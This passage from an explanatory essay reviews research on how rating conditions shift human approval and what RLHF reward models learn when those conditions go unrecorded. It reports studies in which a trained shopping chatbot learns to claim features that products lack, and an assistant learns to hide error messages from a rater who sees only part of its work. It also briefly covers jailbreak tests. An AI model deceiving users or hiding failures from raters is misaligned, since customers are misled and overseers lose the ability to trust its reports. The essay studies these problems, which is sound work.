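*Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022) found the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. In the study, 119 women at Japanese universities responded to the standard trolley dilemma. The share of utilitarian answers was 52.9% for quick judgements, 43.7% after deliberation and 37.0% after a group discussion. These are 63, 52 and 44 of all 119 students, so the same people apparently answered each time. The first drop is a net change of 11 people, and the final figure reflects other people's arguments as well as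 extra time.

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 results from experiments with 14,003 participants in total. The experiments limited people's time, distracted them, tired their self-control or prompted them to think in a particular way. The average effect was in the direction Greene's theory predicts but was not statistically significant, even for dilemmas like the footbridge case. A small effect is still possible, but finding it would take a large experiment.

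In *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys (2018) offer a reason why time makes so little difference. Their participants answered each dilemma twice, first with a short deadline and a pattern to memorise, then with as much time as they liked. More than 70% of the people whose final answer was utilitarian had already given that answer under pressure. Some may have stuck to their first answer to appear consistent, which would hide an effect of thinking time. Tinghög and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the fast and slow conditions to different people.

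Greene himself accepts in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that these dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks they involve separate emotional and rational processes, mainly because of studies of people with brain damage.

How people use their time may matter more than how much they have. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, in which some people were told to think about the reasons for their answers and others to follow their intuitions. The first group was more sensitive to moral norms. For a developer, this is an effect of the instructions as much as of time.

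Comparing quick and slow answers in existing rating data can mislead us about the effect of time pressure, because people answer easy questions faster. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats a short response time as a sign that a rater strongly prefers one option, though a noisy sign because raters and tasks differ in speed. A slow answer may therefore differ from a fast one because the choice was close, not because the rater took longer.

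### When time helps people find out more

Extra time can change people's answers more when there is a fact to work out, such as whether a headline is true. *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago et al., 2020) found that deliberation reduced people's belief in false headlines but not in true ones.

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) examined whether a model could learn to predict slow judgements mainly from fast ones, which are far cheaper to collect. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgements. In one task, they estimated whether a quantity, such as the weight of a blue whale, was above or below a given number. They entered a probability within 15 seconds, then had another minute to revise it, and then three more. In the other task, they judged whether politicians' statements were true, starting with 30 seconds and ending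 with several minutes in which they could search the web.

Participants often started near 50% and became more confident with time, and their slow judgements were more accurate on average. But the fast and slow judgements were more alike than the researchers had hoped, and the researchers concluded that the dataset was a poor test of their idea. Participants could stop early, so some "slow" judgements may have taken only seconds.

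Evans and colleagues also tested what happens when slow judgements are scarce. On the estimation task, one simple method had an average squared error of 0.098 when it learned from all the slow judgements in the training data, and 0.114 when the researchers hid about 97% of them. Always guessing 50% would give an error of 0.138, so the method lost two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. It might lose more on tasks where slow judgements often reverse fast ones.

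Both tasks had correct answers, but questions of approval often don't. The researchers also tried asking scientists how useful a paper was for their own research, which is closer to approval, but they couldn't collect enough data. The experiments on moral dilemmas measure something like approval, but they gave people only seconds or at most a few minutes of extra time. Neither kind of study shows how often people would change their minds about a flattering reply after half an hour, or about an AI system's proposed action after the few hours Christiano had in mind.

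Giving raters more time may not be enough to make them deliberate. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* describes an experiment in which people trained an AI system to play a bargaining game about splitting a sum of money. A fast, intuitive process explained their training decisions better than a slow, deliberative one.

### Tired judges and tired raters

The most famous evidence that fatigue changes judgements comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65% after a food break.

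This would be a very large effect if tiredness or hunger caused it, but the cases did not come up in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole at any time of day, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

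Andreas Glöckner (2016) pointed out that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will make mostly unfavourable ones at the end of a session. His simulations showed that this alone could produce a substantial part of the decline.

A more careful test counts against the theory. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025) analysed a large set of medical judgements, with predictions registered in advance, and found no sign that making many decisions changed the decisions that followed.

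Fatigue could still matter in RLHF, because rating hundreds of chatbot replies is different from the work nurses and judges do. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been mentally tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A developer would want to discount tired judgements but keep well-practised ones, and can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

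A developer could easily test for fatigue by repeating some items early and late in a session and checking whether the average rating shifts. Collecting more ratings would fix the problem if raters only become less consistent, but more ratings from equally tired people would not correct a shift in one direction, such as a growing preference for shorter replies.

### Sunshine and bitter drinks

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore (1983) telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported being more satisfied on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their current mood as evidence about their lives unless something reminds them what caused it.

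Later studies with far more people have not supported this. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) found no reliable link between daily weather and life satisfaction in survey data from more than a million Americans. But weather may barely affect people's moods, so this is weak evidence about mood. Stevie Yap and colleagues (2017) tested mood more directly in nine experiments and found no consistent effect on life satisfaction. The effects they did see were much smaller than in the 1983 study.

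Experiments on disgust seemed closer to approval because they asked for moral judgements. Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz (2011) reported that people judged moral offences more harshly after tasting a bitter drink than after a sweet drink or water. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in 11 laboratories with 1,137 participants and found no such effect. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) had already reviewed the research and estimated that disgust unrelated to the act being judged had an average effect on moral judgement of only d = 0.11, or about zero after correcting for missing studies.

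All of these experiments concern moods unrelated to what people are judging. But when the woman shows a chatbot her work and it flatters her, her pleasure comes from the reply she is rating. That pleasure could influence her rating even if sunshine and bitter drinks have little effect.

### Which effects are established?

Chance variation in approval is well established, and large on difficult items. The evidence is strongest for kidney choices and thin for chatbot replies, where the most direct test involved only ten people. A few seconds of time pressure probably have little effect on answers to moral dilemmas, although the studies don't rule out a small one. The claims about tired judges and passing moods are doubtful because the original findings have alternative explanations or did not hold up in larger studies.

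Developers who can test only a few rating conditions would therefore do better to start with wording and format than with the weather or raters' lunch breaks.

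## How does the information given to raters change approval?

Learning a relevant fact about a reply can lead a rater to reject her earlier rating. If she gives a flattering reply an 8 and then finds a mistake it overlooked, she will probably lower her rating and say that the 8 was wrong, because she had thought the praise was deserved. People rarely disown a rating because the weather has changed, since sunshine gives them no information about the reply.

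A rater could learn many true things, such as what happened to someone who followed the advice, what the AI system did out of sight, what other replies were available, or what the developer will do with her rating. All of these can change her approval, but not all of them work like the discovery of a mistake, so it doesn't follow that raters should know as much as possible.

### Rating advice before and after the purchase

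People often rate a shopping chatbot when the conversation ends, before they know whether the product suits them. Their rating therefore depends on expectations that the chatbot has just influenced. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the benefit a customer expects at this point the foresight value. The hindsight value is the benefit predicted from the facts about the product, regardless of what the chatbot said. A false claim can raise a product's foresight value without raising its hindsight value.

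To see what a chatbot learns from each kind of rating, the researchers simulated a shop. A customer chooses between three products, such as televisions. She needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and usually prefers a lower price. The chatbot knows the features of all three, while she has to ask. The researchers scored the result as follows:

- Buying nothing has a utility of 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature has a utility of −1.
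- Buying a suitable product has a utility equal to the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price she paid. If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B produced all the ratings used for training. It played a customer who talked to the chatbots of two shops and picked the one whose service was more satisfying. Some chatbots learned from choices made at the end of the conversation, and others from choices made after the simulated customer found out whether her purchase had the required feature.

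Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. One chatbot ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When the same chatbot was trained with hindsight, its satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but its utility was higher, at 0.18.

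Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people recruited online, with half using each chatbot. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
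| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same, although one was much worse for its customers. When that chatbot's customers learned the outcome, their average rating fell by 1.1 points (a Cohen's d of about 0.85), a larger effect than that of describing the disease problem in terms of deaths. The drop was probably larger among customers who had bought something, since the others learned nothing new. But this chatbot had learned to mislead people, so the figure doesn't show how much hindsight would change ratings of ordinary advice.

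The human study supports the main finding, but the training results depend on how well a language model stands in for a customer. As a check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority in all ten. Ten scenarios are too few to show that it almost always agrees. If its true agreement rate were 75%, it would still agree on all ten about 6% of the time.

It is hard to deny that the later rating is better in this experiment, because the customer wanted 8K resolution all along and only her belief about the television changed. The researchers made the case unusually clear by giving each customer a fixed requirement and defining the utility themselves.

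Even with hindsight, it matters how much the customer finds out. In one case, a chatbot trained with hindsight said that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, when a $770 one had them too. A customer who bought the $950 one and checked its racks would see no reason to complain unless she knew that the cheaper one had them. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the simulated customer received full information about the options.

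The predicted outcomes can be imperfect. When the researchers used the small chatbot's own model instead of the larger one to simulate outcomes, utility was 0.12, still far better than −0.71. The smaller model made more mistakes, but its mistakes didn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so false claims could not improve the simulated outcome.

### Good decisions and bad luck

The television's resolution was already fixed when the chatbot misdescribed it. Other outcomes depend on chance, and learning about them can make a rater's judgment worse.

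In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to judge medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

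Outcomes also changed how people rated simple gambles. In one experiment, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Participants knew that a fair roulette wheel determined the result, so the result was no evidence of how well he had thought.

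The effect also appeared in a much larger sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

It is less certain that this is a mistake by the raters' own standards. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still gave higher ratings after good outcomes. In the larger study, however, only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that they definitely should. Some participants may have thought the question was about the possible outcomes, which a physician should consider. But perhaps many people don't separate the quality of a decision from its result as sharply as decision theorists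 do.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the rater doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. They add that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. This applies well to the shopping chatbot, because training rewarded it for leaving customers with false beliefs. The students who rated the physician already had all the information he had, so they didn't need the outcome as evidence of what he knew.

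Luck also matters less over many cases. If an AI system recommended the operation to 1,000 patients, about 80 would die, and lower ratings in those cases would make the system's average rating reflect the risk. This works only if ratings fall in proportion to the harm. The drop of 1.1 points in the larger study is too big if raters are meant to judge the physician's reasoning, but surely too small if they are meant to judge the patient's outcome.

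A developer has to decide whether raters should judge the advice or its results. Asking clearly may not be enough. Baron and Hershey told their students to judge the quality of the thinking, but the outcome still affected their ratings. It would be safer to collect that judgement before revealing the outcome, and then ask about the result separately.

### What the rater can't see

Suppose an AI assistant is asked to install software on someone's computer, and the rater sees only a log of messages. The assistant can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the assistant may have skipped the installation, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the errors. The rater has to base her rating on what she thinks probably happened.

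Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use examples like this to analyse what RLHF teaches an assistant when the rater sees only part of what it does. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, a hidden failure looks better to her than a visible one, and the assistant learns to hide errors. The researchers call this deceptive inflation. Compared with an assistant that behaves as well as possible, this one gets better ratings, and the rater overestimates its work more.

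Too much suspicion causes a different problem, called overjustification. Some programs produce no message when they install correctly. If the rater takes this silence as a sign that the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce a long log that she would rather not read. She underestimates the assistant less, but the result is worse by her own standards. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, which leaves the supervisor well informed but with no time to discuss what to do next.

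There is a proof for a simplified setting where the same events always produce the same log. In that setting, if the behaviour that earns the best ratings is not actually best for the rater, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

An obvious remedy is to work out what the rater believed and adjust for it. Suppose the developer knows her beliefs exactly. She sees a log that reports a successful installation, and thinks it equally likely that the assistant left error messages on or switched them off. Her approval of the log is then the average of the values she gives to the two possibilities:

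approval of the log = 0.5 × value with errors on + 0.5 × value with errors off

If her approval is 6, the two values could be 6 and 6, 10 and 2, or 2 and 10. She would rate the log the same way in each case, so more ratings of it would confirm the 6 without showing which pair is right. Even unlimited ratings won't help if the two possibilities never produce different logs. A model that learned 2 and 10 would teach the assistant to switch error messages off, even though she might hate that.

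The same holds in general. Let G list the value of every possible course of events, and let B give the probability the rater assigns to each course of events, given each thing she might see. Her ratings depend on G only through the averages B·G. The developer can therefore replace G with G + G′ without changing any predicted rating, as long as B·G′ = 0 and the new values could still be sums of rewards for individual states. In the example, G′ lowers one value by 4 and raises the other by 4.

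Sometimes no such G′ exists and the ratings determine the differences between the values, as in the example with the long log. Lang and colleagues also tried adjusting for the rater's beliefs in four simulated cases. Standard RLHF chose the wrong action in all four, and the adjusted method chose the right one in three. In one of those three, the ratings still did not determine the values, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

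None of this involved human raters, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. The analysis also assumes that the developer knows the rater's beliefs, which would be very difficult in practice. But that assumption strengthens the negative result, because the values can remain undetermined even when the developer knows those beliefs.

Her approval of the log is definite, and a predictor could learn it accurately, but it doesn't show how she would rate each possibility if she could see which had occurred. To find that out, someone has to show at least some raters more of what happened. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive ratings from people who see everything with many cheap ones from people who don't. The developer would still have to choose which hidden details are worth a rater's time.

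### Seeing the alternatives

Information about other options can also reverse a preference. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Which dictionary students valued more depended on whether they saw only one or both (average prices are on Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning). Hsee also asked 202 students about two CD players, one with better sound and the other with room for more discs. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports those prices.

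| Item | Price when seen alone | Price when seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary with 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| Dictionary with 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |
| CD player with room for 20 discs, poorer sound | $256 | $204 |
| CD player with room for 5 discs, better sound | $212 | $228 |

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge in isolation. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know that a torn cover is bad. When they see both dictionaries, they can judge the number of entries by comparison. The sound quality of the CD players was similarly hard to judge because it was given as a technical measure of distortion.

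Hsee tested this by telling some students the range of distortion found in most CD players. They valued the player with better sound more highly whether they saw the players separately ($222 against $177) or side by side ($222 against $186). The reversal disappeared, so raters may not need to see the alternatives if they have a fact to compare an option against.

These cases suggest that people judge better with the alternatives in front of them. A later experiment, Hsee (1998), gives stronger evidence. People who saw only one of two dinnerware sets valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more highly, which is easier to defend because it has more usable pieces.

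But comparison doesn't always seem to correct a mistake. Hsee and colleagues describe a study in which people imagined settling a money dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, while the other gave each of them $500. When people saw the settlements together, 75% found the first more acceptable. When the settlements appeared one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Comparison makes it obvious that the equal split gives them $100 less, but it may also make them care less about being treated equally. Someone who thinks fairness should count for more than $100 has no reason to trust the comparison over the separate ratings.

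People also usually live with only one of the options they compared. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argue that this leads people to mispredict how they will feel, an argument that Anvari, Olsen and colleagues discuss in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. A difference in screen quality may seem important when two televisions are side by side in a shop, but hardly matter at home with only one.

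The accuracy of a chatbot's reply, like the number of dictionary entries, is often hard to judge without a comparison, while a friendly tone is as easy to judge alone as the torn cover. This could explain part of the difference that Bansal and colleagues found between scores and pairwise choices, since people choosing between two replies have different information as well as a different answer format. Asking people to score two replies side by side would help to separate the effect of the information from that of the format.

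A developer could also favour one kind of reply by choosing what appears next to it, without telling raters anything false. Hsee similarly advises job applicants to seek an interview alongside their rivals if their strengths are hard to judge in isolation, and a separate interview if their strengths are more obvious.

### Knowing what the rating is for

A rater can also learn something unrelated to the item's quality. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied people playing the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so turning down an unfair offer costs the second player money.

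*Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU, describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each and payouts of $1 to $6. Participants responded to proposals for splitting money, which came from other people or from an AI system. Some were told that their choices would train an AI to make proposals, while others were not. Those who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money.

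Participants who knew about the training knew that an AI would learn from their answers, but they had no new information about the offer. A $2 share is worth $2 whether or not an AI learns from the response. Someone might accept a poor offer for herself but reject it when she thinks her choice will teach a machine how to treat people. Both choices can be sincere, since the first depends on what she will put up with and the second on what she wants the machine to learn.

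This makes it hard to say which group's ratings were more accurate. A developer who wants to predict how people will respond to offers in ordinary life has a reason to prefer the choices of people who didn't know about the training. But a developer deciding how an AI should divide money may want people to know what their choices will do, since many would consider that relevant.

Once raters have been told that their choices will train an AI, they may also find it hard to return to their ordinary behavior. In a WashU study, participants continued to behave differently after hearing that their choices would no longer be used for training. Experienced annotators may therefore be a poor source of ordinary reactions, even when a developer tells them that a particular set of ratings won't train an AI.

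## What does a model learn when the rating context is left unspecified?

A training set usually mixes judgements from many rating contexts without recording the context of each. Raters differ in whether they were in a hurry and whether they saw one reply or several. An approval predictor that receives only the prompt and the reply has to give each reply one score, so training has to combine the judgements. If the developer doesn't choose how, the training formula and the make-up of the data determine how they are combined.

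Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the judgements but is never given to the model. This can include the rater's identity and any part of the rating context. *Z-Reward* (2026) gives an example from a project that trained a model to judge AI-generated images. Raters had a long guide with 15 example images for each score level, and could compare an image with others made from the same prompt. The finished model receives only one image and its prompt.

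### Learning from scores

Suppose a predictor learns from ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. A common method is to choose the predictions that make the average squared error as small as possible. If the predictor gives reply x the score f, and R is a rating of x drawn at random from the data, the average squared error is

E[(R − f)²] = E[R²] − 2f·E[R] + f²

The slope of this expression in f is 2f − 2E[R], which is zero when f equals the average rating, E[R]. Now let w_c be the share of the ratings of x that came from context c. Ratings within a context average A(x, c), so the best score is

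f(x) = Σ_c w_c · A(x, c)

The predictor therefore learns the average of A(x, c), weighted by how often each context c occurred in the data. Chance variation cancels out if there are enough ratings. The predictor learns this average whether or not the developer intended it.

In the example of the woman who shows a chatbot her work, let p be the share of her ratings that she gave at once, with the rest given after half an hour's thought. The flattering reply X gets 8 at once and 4 later, so its average is 8p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 4p. Reply Y, which corrects her mistake, gets 6 at once and 7 later, so its average is 6p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − p. X has the higher average only if 4 + 4p > 7 − p, or p > 0.6.

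| Share of immediate ratings (p) | Score of X (flatters) | Score of Y (corrects) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.55 | 6.2 | 6.45 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 |

The evasive reply Z scores 2 + p and always comes last.

The value of p may depend only on cost. If quick ratings are cheap and a developer collects five of them for every slow one, p is about 0.83 and X wins. If the developer collects equal numbers of each, Y wins, even though the rater's opinions are the same.

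The shares of quick and slow ratings can also differ from one reply to another. If all the ratings of X were quick and all the ratings of Y were slow, X would score 8 and Y would score 7, even though half of all the ratings were slow. Assigning replies to contexts at random prevents this problem but not the first one.

### Learning from choices

Pairwise training combines the contexts differently. The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a single score, so it cannot represent a preference between two replies that reverses from one context to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when the context is hidden, the resulting scores rank replies by their Borda count.

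The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each reply by the probability that it beats a reply drawn at random from the set under comparison, where drawing the reply itself counts as half a win. Each rating context acts like a group of voters whose size is its share of the data.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a compact version of the proof, and trace its central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. It has three steps:

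1. Training adjusts the scores until no small change would make the recorded choices more probable. For reply i, this happens when the model's predicted win rate against a random reply equals the actual one. In symbols, the average of 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) over all replies j equals the Borda count of i.
2. Every reply faces the same set of opponents, so the left-hand side is the same function for every reply. Call it F(r_i). It rises whenever r_i rises.
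3. If reply i has a higher Borda count than reply k, then F(r_i) is greater than F(r_k), and so r_i must be greater than r_k.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give each reply any score. It also assumes that a best fit exists, which isn't true in the example because Z never wins a comparison, so training would lower its score forever. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty for scores far from zero.

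Suppose p is 0.55 and the woman always picks the reply she would rate higher in that context. X beats Y in 55% of comparisons, and both always beat Z. X's Borda count is (0.5 + 0.55 + 1) / 3 = 0.68, and Y's is (0.5 + 0.45 + 1) / 3 = 0.65. Pairwise training therefore ranks X first, while averaging ranks Y first, 6.45 to 6.2. The two methods disagree whenever p is between 0.5 and 0.6.

They disagree because a choice doesn't record how much better the winner was. X wins by two points when she chooses at once, and Y wins by three when she has had time to think, but both wins count the same. Real choices are less consistent. If hers varied by chance as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, with one rating point equal to one unit of score, X would overtake Y at about p = 0.56.

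At p = 0.55, X scores only about 0.2 higher than Y, but reinforcement learning can magnify a small gap. The usual method rewards the chatbot for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. Under ideal training, a gap of g multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply by e^(g/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1 and the chatbot originally gave X and Y equally often, it will give X about seven times as often as Y after training. At p = 0.45 the gap is reversed, and it will give Y about seven times as often as X. A modest change in the share of hurried raters could therefore turn a chatbot that usually corrects people into one that usually flatters them.

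### The effect of the other replies

A reply's Borda count also depends on which other replies are in the set. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model asked for several replies often gives the same answer in slightly different words, and that these near-duplicates can change the scores.

Suppose we add a reply W that flatters the woman a little less skilfully than X. She rates W 7 at once and 3 after half an hour, so it always loses to X. W beats Y when she chooses at once, but loses to Y when she has had time to think. If p is 0.45, she makes most of her choices after having time to think.

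| Reply | Average rating | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (flatters) | 5.8 | – | 45% | 0.74 |
| Y (corrects) | 6.55 | 55% | – | 0.65 |
| W (flatters less well) | 4.8 | 0% | 45% | 0.49 |
| Z (evades) | 2.45 | 0% | 0% | 0.13 |

Y has the highest average and wins most comparisons against every other reply, yet pairwise training ranks X first. This happens because the set includes W, a weaker copy of X that X beats. With W in the set, X comes first whenever p exceeds one third. Siththaranjan and colleagues use another example to prove that this kind of conflict can occur even when the majority agrees with the average on every pair.

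Some developers collect several choices for each pair of replies and keep only the majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, pairwise training then ranks replies by the number of majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. Y wins all three of its contests in the table, so this routine step would put Y back in first place. *Differential Voting* (2026) develops training formulas that directly approximate the Copeland rule and another voting rule, so developers can choose a rule deliberately.

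Real reward models are more constrained than the one in the theorem because they compute all their scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some simple models of this kind can score a reply below another even when every rater prefers the lower-scored reply. The Borda count is therefore a guide to the target of pairwise training, which a trained model may not reach.

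### More choices would not recover the average

A developer who wanted the average could not, in general, work it out from comparisons, however many there were. Imagine a second woman who prefers X by three points at once and Y by two points later, the reverse of the first woman's margins. If p is 0.5, Y has the higher average for the first woman and X for the second, by half a point in each case. But if both always choose the reply they rate higher, they make the same choices in the same proportions. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average from comparisons alone.

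Response times are a rough sign of how strong a preference is, so they could supply some of the missing information, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes. But its method assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they answer. A rater with a time limit would probably settle for less, and her fast answer might look like a strong preference.

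Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pairwise training ranks replies by their average rating if the hidden context shifts each reply's rating independently and the shifts follow the same reasonable distribution for every reply. Ordinary chance variation may come close to meeting these conditions. For example, a rater who sometimes misreads a sentence adds similar noise to the ratings of all replies. Time to think doesn't meet the conditions, because half an hour's thought lowers the rating of flattery and raises that of a correction.

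As with tired raters, more data would not correct a shift in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) illustrates this with raters under psychological strain. If 20% of choices come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of reply, the overall rate rises by 3 points however many choices the developer collects. Starting from an even split, that would add about 0.12 to the score gap. The figures are invented, and nobody has measured whether strain has such an effect on RLHF raters. The same arithmetic would apply to any of the better-established context effects.

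### Why the usual test misses the problem

Developers usually test a reward model on judgements that they held back from training. This test can favour the wrong model if those judgements come from the same mix of contexts as the training data.

Suppose the developer wants to know what the woman thinks after half an hour, but 55% of the held-back choices are immediate ones. A model that ranks Y above X, as she does after thinking, will be right in only 45% of the comparisons between them. The test would lead the developer to discard it for a worse model that ranks X above Y and is right in 55%.

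*AltRA-Test* (2026), which concerns language models that stand in for human raters, notes that if a model repeats people's errors, any test that uses those people's judgements as the reference will count the errors as successes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that checking whether raters agree with one another doesn't help either if they all worked under the same conditions.

Testing each context separately would expose the difference, because the model that favours X would predict every immediate choice between X and Y correctly and every later one incorrectly. This test is possible only if someone recorded the context of each choice.

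### Two instructions in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset of chatbot replies from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had compared some pairs of replies by which was more helpful and honest, and others by which was less harmful. A model trained on both sets together doesn't receive the instruction raters followed for each pair.

In the original data, a model can often infer the instruction from the prompt, since most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. This makes the experiment cleaner but less realistic. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the human raters, it agreed with their original choices only 63% of the time.

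They then trained three reward models and gave them pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One reply in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

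The combined model preferred the harmful reply in a quarter of cases. That compromise came from the proportions of the data and the voting rule, and nobody had told the raters to make it.

The researchers also trained models that predict a range of scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that a reply does well in some hidden contexts and badly in others, so it can serve as a warning even if nobody recorded the contexts. In one version, the replies accounted for 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. When the researchers judged each reply by the bottom of its range, the rate of harmful preferences fell to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. This is a sensible precaution against jailbreaks, but it is also a new rule for combining contexts, one that gives most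 of the weight to the harshest judgement.

### Five versions of one form

The instructions in that experiment differed openly, but smaller differences in a form can also affect the trained model. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), an early study of this effect, Kern, Eckman and colleagues asked 917 people recruited online to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Each person used one of five versions of the form, assigned at random. One version showed both labels on a single screen. Two put them on successive screens, in opposite orders. In the last two, people applied one label to all their tweets, then went through them again for the other.

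The share of labels marking a tweet as offensive ranged from 51.6% with the single screen to 59.0%, and the share marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%. The researchers use the term "annotation sensitivity" for this dependence on the collection method and for its effects on trained models.

They trained separate copies of BERT, a small language model then common in this kind of work, on the labels from each version. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement between the models' predictions ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. For offensive language, the model trained on the single-screen labels differed most from the others.

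This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Different people labelled the tweets in each version, and there was only one set of labels per version, so some of the disagreement between models would have arisen even with identical forms. Models also predicted labels from their own version of the form no better than labels from other versions, whereas one would expect them to do better if each form had produced a distinct kind of judgement. The effects of the form were perhaps too small to detect amid the disagreement among raters.

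Kern and colleagues found no version that was clearly best, and recommend collecting labels with several. That would protect a developer from the quirks of a single form, but it would also produce another mixture, and somebody would have to set its proportions.

### When language models do the rating

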